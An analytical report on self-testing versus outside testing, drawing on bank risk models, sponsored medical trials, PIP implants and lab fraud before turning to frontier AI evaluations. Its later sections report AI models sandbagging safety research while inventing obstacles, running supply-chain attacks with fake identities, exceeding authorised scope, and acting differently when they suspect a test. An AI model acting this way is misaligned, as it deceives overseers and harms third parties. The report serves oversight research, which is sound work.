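| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure is rough, and the period included a severe recession, when even an honest forecast might have been too low. The comparison between banks lending to the same company is better evidence about incentives, and it implies a smaller shortfall. Correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%.

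Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with plenty of capital. The understatement was larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. It was smaller for the few companies with a public credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with the rating.

Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models. The problem was mostly in new lending. By 2010, default estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the model rules.

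Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers. Banks could have done this without falsifying any numbers, and a supervisor who inspected the model would have found nothing wrong with it. An AI regulator that approves a developer's test method could be misled in the same way if staff then leave their most promising attacks out of the test.

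### When several banks rate the same loan

In the United States, several banks often form a syndicate to share one large loan to a company. The borrower, contract and date are the same for every bank, so the banks' risk estimates should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners in the same syndicate.

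Some banks might have optimistic models and happen to hold little capital, so Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual optimism and looked at how its estimates changed with its capital. Low capital was still linked to low estimates. The link was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate tends to be worth more or is harder to challenge. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they left out information the lenders had used to set those prices.

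In an earlier version of their work, Plosser and Santos reported differences of up to one percentage point in the average default probability for a whole portfolio. A one-point gap is the difference between expecting 10 and 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers.

Banks can disagree about the risk of the same loans without any of them cheating. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared nine large American banks and found that their risk estimates for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link disagreement to banks' models, access to private information and incentives.

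A regulator that receives two different attack success rates for the same AI model shouldn't assume that the lower one is dishonest. It would have more reason to suspect dishonesty if the lower rate usually came from whichever party needed the model to pass.

### Trading losses that exceed the bank's own estimate

A bank can check its trading model every day by comparing its losses with its value-at-risk estimate, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that a bank's losses exceeded its own estimates substantially more often in the quarter after its equity capital fell.

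In their first draft, from 2014, Begley and colleagues calculated that a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many of these exceptions. A bank that would otherwise have had exceptions on 1% of days, as the rules intend, would have them on 3%.

Honest error is a serious rival explanation, because a market crash can reduce a bank's equity and also produce losses that no reasonable model would have predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore separate exceptions into a part due to markets moving more than the model predicted and a part due to the bank reporting less risk than its model implied. They then test whether the part due to underreporting grows as equity falls.

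They also use a threshold in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting suddenly changes. Banks' behaviour fitted this change in incentives, and there is no reason to expect the effects of a market crash to line up with that threshold. This test is more convincing than their finding that under-reporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, since models built in good faith also perform badly then.

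### Industry-sponsored medical studies

Medicine has a much larger record of sponsored tests. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others.

Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other studies were favourable, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). If conclusions matched results in 90 out of 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones. The 0.83 estimate comes from six papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true gap could be very small.

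The review didn't find that companies run sloppier studies. *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* (McAvoy, 2017) reports that sponsored and non-sponsored studies did equally well on assigning patients to treatments, following them up and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks for bias can't explain the sponsored studies' more favourable results.

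The bias may enter before those checks begin. A company can compare its new drug with a weak rival, or with a good rival at too low a dose, and then run the trial properly. An AI developer can likewise choose mild attacks, carry them out carefully and keep complete records. A regulator that checked only how the tests were carried out would find no fault in either case.

Companies may pay mainly for studies of products that already look promising, in which case some of the extra successes are real. The review can't rule this out, because nobody assigned sponsors to products at random. It also covered published results, so if companies left more of their failures unpublished than other sponsors did, the missing studies would account for part of the gap.

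### JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012

JPMorgan's trading losses give some idea of what happens inside a bank when it approves a bad model, which statistics on thousands of loans or trials can't show. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed its spare cash. By early 2012 it had built up such large bets on credit derivatives (contracts tied to the risk that companies default) that other traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale. The bets lost more than $6.2 billion.

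In the first quarter of 2012, the bank introduced a new value-at-risk model that understated the unit's risk. According to a summary of the bank's task force report in CFO, a finance magazine, a risk committee had approved the model. Reviewers had noticed that staff did the calculations in spreadsheets and described the process as "error prone", but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate it.

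Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said that calculation mistakes, which he blamed on sloppy implementation, had made the risk figure too low, according to International Business Times UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that the unit was under pressure to minimise the risk it reported. Staff therefore had little reason to look for a mistake in a model that produced a lower number.

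The people responsible for overseeing the unit's risks were badly placed to do so. CFO reports that the unit's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The unit's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the positions. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists the unit's former head of market risk among the witnesses senators called to explain the losses.

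American supervisors had told banks in 2011 that validators needed enough influence to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers had the access and knowledge to find a weakness, but finding it made no difference. An outside attacker without access to the spreadsheets would probably have missed it.

In May 2012, Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, said it had judged the new model inadequate and gone back to the old one, according to Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle*. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). Cavanagh said the bank had also strengthened its model review group. American supervisors relaxed their guidance on model reviews in April 2026.

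### The PIP breast implants

An outside certifier faces no pressure from a trading desk to produce a lower number, but it can still miss a fraud. From 2001 to 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants made with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for use in people. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. During this time, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified that PIP met European safety rules.

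TÜV Rheinland has always argued that it was required to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The owner of PIP, the manufacturer, went to prison for fraud and the company was bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. Courts have disagreed for more than a decade about what the certifier should have noticed.

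A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that, under EU law, a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices and could rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). But the court also held that a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. This left national courts to decide what counted as evidence and whether the certifier had seen any.

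DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled in February 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. The check is simple arithmetic. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only ten tonnes, two-thirds of the implants must contain something else.

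Three months later, a Paris appeal court also ruled against TÜV Rheinland, in a case brought by 2,700 women, as Cyprus Mail's *French court* (2021) reported. TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), notes that the court dismissed the claims of many plaintiffs. The amounts awarded have also varied. In 2023 the court in Aix-en-Provence awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

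German judges have taken the opposite view. According to DW, one court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's job was to monitor PIP's quality controls and that nobody had asked it to make unannounced inspections or examine the silicone. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that the last German claim had failed and that German courts had dismissed more than 240 in all.

In January 2024, nearly 14 years after the scandal broke, a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay over €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs. The court found that PIP's gel orders had not matched its production since 2002, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

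The French view seems more useful for regulators, whatever the right answer on compensation. TÜV Rheinland could have become suspicious without cutting open an implant, just by comparing two sets of figures that PIP needed for its own accounts. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's computing bill for testing with the number of test runs in its report. If the bill covered five runs and the report covered one, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

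The EU strengthened unannounced visits by notified bodies after the scandal, though the Commission has since proposed limiting them.

### Laboratories that copied their results

Some outside testers have also deceived their clients and the regulator, as PIP did its certifier. FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warned that a growing number of outside laboratories, many of them in China and India, were producing data that they had fabricated or copied from other manufacturers' files.

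By July 2026, FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed three Chinese laboratories whose study data the agency rejects entirely: Mid-Link in Tianjin, and SDWH (part of Soochow University) and CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. The agency sent warning letters to Mid-Link and SDWH in September 2024 and announced in May 2025 that it was rejecting all their data. It added CCIC Huatongwei to the list in June 2026.

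The agency explained its decision on CCIC Huatongwei in a 51-page letter. Several of the laboratory's studies tested whether materials harm muscle when implanted in rabbits. Different materials had produced identical results under the microscope, which is very unlikely with living tissue. The laboratory also reported the same weights for guinea pigs in separate studies, and steadier weight gain in mice than real mice show. In one 13-week study, the handwritten marks and signatures on the daily observation sheets were identical from week two to week nine, and FDA (2026) concluded that someone had photocopied them.

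Matching weights are strong evidence because they rarely occur by chance. If each guinea pig could have any of 50 weights with equal probability, the weights of ten animals would match those of another ten, in order, about once in 100 quadrillion comparisons. Real weights cluster around an average, which makes matches more likely, but still far too rare for chance to explain a pattern across many reports.

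The laboratory's replies didn't help its case. It blamed the identical tissue results on a pathologist who had since resigned. A technician said no symptoms were recorded because he wrote "normal" whenever he judged a symptom unrelated to the product. Some of the documents the laboratory submitted in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the agency was already rejecting.

The laboratory had the separate quality assurance unit that the rules require, but this formal separation did not stop the copying, which continued for years across several types of study.

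The FDA holds the manufacturers that hired these laboratories responsible for checking the results. The manufacturers could have spotted data showing mice growing at a constant rate. But Lenz (2025) points out in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* that a manufacturer can't tell that its results match another client's, because it never sees the other report. Many companies also lack the expertise to check the tests. The FDA can find duplicated results because it sees reports from many manufacturers.

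An AI regulator would have the same advantage if it required testing firms to submit their full logs. It could check whether a firm had sold two developers the same set of attacks as new, or whether answers supposedly from different models were word-for-word identical.

Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) quotes an FDA notice of 25 June 2026 that reports a continuing increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories. The agency encourages manufacturers to use accredited laboratories but says they must still check the data themselves. It tells them to verify outside cybersecurity tests as well, although its letters to the three laboratories concern animal and other laboratory studies. In 2024, the FDA said that patients might be using devices that had reached the market based on bad data, and that it was reviewing past submissions.

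### Why an outside tester isn't automatically a better one

If JPMorgan had hired an outside firm to validate its model, that firm would have had less to fear from the bank's traders, but it might not have seen the spreadsheets, and it would have wanted the bank's business the following year. TÜV Rheinland had no share in PIP's profits from cheap silicone, but PIP paid it for certification and mostly chose what it saw. The Chinese laboratories were also separate companies, and they could save money by copying old results instead of running new experiments.

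These failures call for different remedies. A bank's validator needs protection from the people whose model is under review, and the power to stop them using it. A certifier needs the right to take its own samples and see records that the manufacturer didn't prepare for the inspection. Surprise inspections, access to raw data and comparisons across clients might have stopped a laboratory from photocopying its observation sheets, which neither of the first two remedies would have done.

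A regulator that required "external testing" without further conditions could still face any of these problems except the pressure an employee feels from a boss. It would also lose some of the access employees have. Outside testing is still worth requiring, because the bank studies show that firms tend to understate their risk when they measure it themselves, but the regulator has to check the outside testers too.

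### What the records and the cases leave out

The failures at JPMorgan and PIP became famous because they were so large, so they can't show how often validators or certifiers fail. Investigators also seldom study the successes, so they rarely have anything to compare the disasters with. Suppose validators were rushed for all ten disastrous models out of 1,000, but also for 900 of the 990 that worked well. Rushing would then explain very little, but supervisors who examined only the ten disasters could easily mistake it for the cause.

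The FDA's cases also overrepresent clumsy fraud, because a laboratory that photocopies signatures is easier to catch than one that uses software to generate slightly different weights for every animal. The three rejected laboratories are therefore weak evidence of what share of laboratories invent data, and those that do it carefully may still be operating.

Field data solve part of this problem because they include banks that reported honestly as well as those that didn't. Behn and colleagues could estimate the average understatement and identify the banks most prone to it, which no investigation of a single bank could have shown. But their data don't show who left out bad news or whether a manager had asked for it, the kind of detail JPMorgan's task force got by questioning staff.

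The bank data are selective too. The German records cover only loans of at least €1.5 million, and the same-company comparison includes only companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks. Syndicated loans are larger still. A bank may take more care over its risk estimates for such loans because it knows other lenders are rating the same borrower, so the bias could be worse for small loans that nobody else rates. Value-at-risk exceptions occur only when markets move, so a bank can understate its risk through a long calm period without having one.

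Researchers could repeat the German study with AI test reports only if several testers with different incentives assessed the same model and someone recorded how often it failed after release. Germany's central bank had been collecting loan records since 1993, long before anyone thought of using them to check the banks' honesty. An AI regulator that wants similar evidence in ten years would have to start requiring records of failures now.

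## What outside testing of frontier AI has found, and its limits

Nothing comparable to the German loan records exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The closest substitute is a few cases in which a developer and an outsider tested the same model and both results became public. These cases show how much assessments of a model's danger depend on the test used, but they rarely establish how dangerous the model is.

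The best-documented example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, gives the company's own results and summarizes outside tests. The outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, covers the firm's tests of the model's hacking ability. In December, the institute published further hacking tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers a newer version of the model.

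### The same model, tested twice

| Question | Tester | Version and access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can hidden instructions hijack the model? | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, full access | OpenAI's own automated attacker | 0.21% of attacks succeeded |
| Can hidden instructions hijack the model? | Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 1,810 selected attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success rate |
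| Does it attack systems outside its task? | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, cyber safeguards off | The hardest problems in one hacking benchmark | No attacks |
| Does it attack systems outside its task? | AI Security Institute | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, cyber safeguards off | 499 simulated runs | Attacks in 60 runs (12%) |
| Does it undermine safety research? | AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra in a simulated AI company | The institute's existing set of tests | No sabotage |
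| Does it undermine safety research? | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, full access | Matched coding tasks | Worse work on safety research |
| How well can it hack? | Irregular | GPT-6 Astra, in work with OpenAI | 226 challenges | Solved 86, none in the hardest class |
| How well can it hack? | AI Security Institute | GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards off | 12 runs, median cost $168 | Broke into the network every time |

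The prompt injection results differ partly because OpenAI reported how often a single attack worked, while Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would work. If single attacks succeed 0.21% of the time on average, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed in at most about 3.1% of scenarios. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it had used to train the model, and a model should do well against attacks like those it was trained on.

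Tests of whether Astra attacks systems outside its task have given conflicting results on whether it is safer than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

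The institute also gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in outside software projects, using fake identities to win over the people reviewing the code. The institute published its full report later in September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra carried out complete attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The system card's lower figure of 12% probably comes from a different set of runs, since, according to the card, the institute was still doing follow-up experiments.

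Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in the institute's, and both results may be right because the tests checked for different kinds of misconduct. OpenAI designed its test to check for a failure it already knew about, after earlier models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's test would have seen a perfect score of zero, although OpenAI itself warned that this was limited evidence about other tasks.

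The institute's result may overstate the danger to real software projects. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it may have attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, a clearer instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds reduced complete attacks from 26 in 50 runs to four in 49.

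OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about Astra's hacking ability than the outside tester Irregular did. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", which it defines partly as the ability to develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help. Irregular found that Astra performed much better than Sol, which had solved only 34 of the 226 challenges, but found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. A regulator who assumed that developers always play down danger would have expected the opposite. OpenAI may have been cautious, though a frightening rating also advertises a model's capability.

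The institute's December tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

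The test conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. If Sol also had that extra access, its failures suggest that the access alone wasn't enough to succeed. The institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but they are much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a company whose security staff are monitoring its network.

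The low cost also makes attack budgets harder to compare. Person-months are the natural measure for tests of banks, but a five-hour run with no human attacker counts as almost nothing by that measure. Reports on AI attackers need to give the number of runs and the computing cost instead.

Even a small version change can matter. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier simulated network, and the newer one succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the older one. Luck could explain this difference, since two equally capable versions would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. But the newer version also passed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done.

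### What developers find that outsiders miss

The institute found no sign that Astra sabotaged safety research. On 4 November, two months after the launch, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. Sol showed essentially no gap between the two.

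The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI argues that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

This kind of failure is hard to see from outside because any single bad answer looks like an ordinary mistake. A tester would need roughly 490 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%. Outsiders can run that many, as Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models for deception, showed when it ran one scenario 10,000 times in a three-day test of Astra. But OpenAI's staff had a reason to compare those two descriptions, having worked with the model every day and noticed something odd.

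The report is also strong evidence because publishing it was against OpenAI's interest. OpenAI told the public that its best model had quietly done bad work and that the company's monitors hadn't caught it. It had already admitted in the system card that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. A regulator that dismissed all developers' tests as marketing would lose findings like these.

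However, a company that publishes one unflattering report may still withhold others. Banks' validators at least work within a system that supervisors examine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and seven got 0% for the role they gave to internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice, but a regulator can't hold them to a check they never promised.

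### Independent scores that a company can still select

Developers can still report results selectively when an outsider does the scoring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The votes produce a closely watched ranking. The site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before launching its Llama 4 models.

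If all 27 versions had been equally good and luck typically moved a score by ten points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Some versions were probably better than others, though, and finding the best one is a legitimate reason to test. The public ranking becomes misleading when readers don't know how many versions a company tried, or when some companies can try many more than their competitors.

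The site's operators replied that a company isn't being unfair to its rivals by submitting more versions. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models, so they had an interest in the outcome. The study concerns general quality, not safety, but the same arrangement would let a developer hire an honest red team five times and send the regulator only one of the reports.

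### What happens after an outsider finds a problem

An outside test can help the public only if somebody acts on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers classed 179 of them as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

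A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular step, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it. A jailbreak that a company fixed quietly would therefore be counted in the 86%, so the share of problems that companies ignored must be lower, perhaps much lower. Quiet fixes can be sensible, because announcing one may tell attackers where to look, but outsiders must then test again to learn whether the problem was fixed.

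Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers traced 40 of 211 adverse findings to some use in policy, and only one case led to binding action. AI regulators could ask developers to respond to every finding, as the FDA asks device makers to do, and could keep the answers confidential.

### How deep an evaluator can look

Outside evaluators often get less access than a developer's staff. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, described with the same "box" terms as penetration tests of medical devices.

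| Level | What evaluators get | What it helps them detect | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and minimal information | Dangerous abilities and jailbreaks; with the reasoning, whether a low score reflects a refusal or a real limit | A minor update |
| AL2 (grey box) | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each word, and substantial information about training and safeguards | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss; blind spots in the developer's tests | A large jump in ability |
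| AL3 (white box) | Full access to the model's internal workings, with the ability to retrain it | Abilities that safety training has hidden; internal signs of deception | A step change in ability |

Time matters as much as access for outside testers. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

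Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators deeper access. A model's word probabilities can help a rival work out its size and design, and an evaluator who can retrain a model could make it more dangerous. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by, for example, keeping the model on their own computers and recording everything evaluators do.

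Permissive tests can also endanger uninvolved people. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts in July 2026. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to help its attack. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. An outside tester with deep access therefore needs containment as good as the developer's.

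### When the model suspects a test

Car makers have built engines that recognised an emissions test and polluted less during it. AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, without anyone designing them to, and this may change how they behave. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can do so throughout.

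Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning to measure how reasoning about being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed such reasoning, the share of runs in which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it in a separate comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These changes are good evidence that the reasoning affected behaviour, because the researchers altered it deliberately.

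Newer models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned this possibility in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

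A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. In the worst case, though, such suspicion could greatly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, evaluators would see about four cases of misbehaviour in a thousand runs, instead of the 100 they would see if it never suspected one.

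Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume awareness affects every black-box test. Charnock and colleagues would still accept black-box access for minor updates. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but its experiments support the claim that outputs alone can mislead.

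Developers face the same problem but have better tools for dealing with it. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to a model's awareness of being evaluated in two of its models, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants developers to let outside evaluators suppress these signals too.

OpenAI can also test models on its own employees' real work, which outsiders can't do without the company's private records. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks to compare how Astra and Sol would have finished them. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, far less than in Apollo's invented scenarios, although the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

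### Who evaluators depend on

Many outside evaluators, including those OpenAI uses, rely on the developer for payment, permission to publish and access to the model. Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the company's permission to test again.

Two details show how this dependence works. Apollo couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of an older model. In its article on Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. Irregular's findings were not flattering, and the thanks don't show that it softened them, but a firm that wants to test a developer's next model has little reason to offend that developer.

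Evaluators also have personal and financial ties to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that promotes independent testing. Bak-Coleman argues that its members are closely connected to AI companies through donors and through staff who move between the two. For example, the head of one member organisation previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

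The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to meet conditions on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The forum could close those gaps by changing a few lines. Bak-Coleman's more serious objection is that no such standard can stop a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with future access. Only a legal right of access would prevent that.

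Excluding everyone with past ties to developers would rule out many of the people who can test frontier models. Bias also doesn't require a long history with the client, as shown by the forensic experts who leaned towards whichever side had hired them. Disclosure and a waiting period seem more practical than a ban, though neither would have changed those experts' scores.

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees to explain what they have seen. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns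 or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

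Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule on confidential information, since a company can't let each employee decide what to share. But staff who watched the dispute may now tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Evaluators can't easily measure that loss because they don't know what staff withheld.

### Proposals for outside assessment and their critics

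Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, which is roughly the best current practice. At the second, they use more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Regulators therefore cannot currently rely on an outside audit to rule out deception by a determined developer.

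The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a central body to handle accreditation and funding. If developers paid their fees through such a body and it chose the evaluators, the arrangement would share two features with the Gujarat trial. The federation overstates the case when it says that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests and vendors they select. The UK government runs its own tests, though it usually needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

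Several heads of AI companies called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out what would make such an arrangement credible:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
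- Evaluators should publish their findings and evidence, with only limited and temporary redactions, and be able to speak directly to the board.
- They should have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

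As with Amodei's proposal, the company would still decide what was too sensitive to publish, unless someone else settled disputes. The conditions also forbid other significant business between the evaluator and the company, but not payment for the evaluation itself. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one embedded contract could therefore meet the conditions and still fear losing it.

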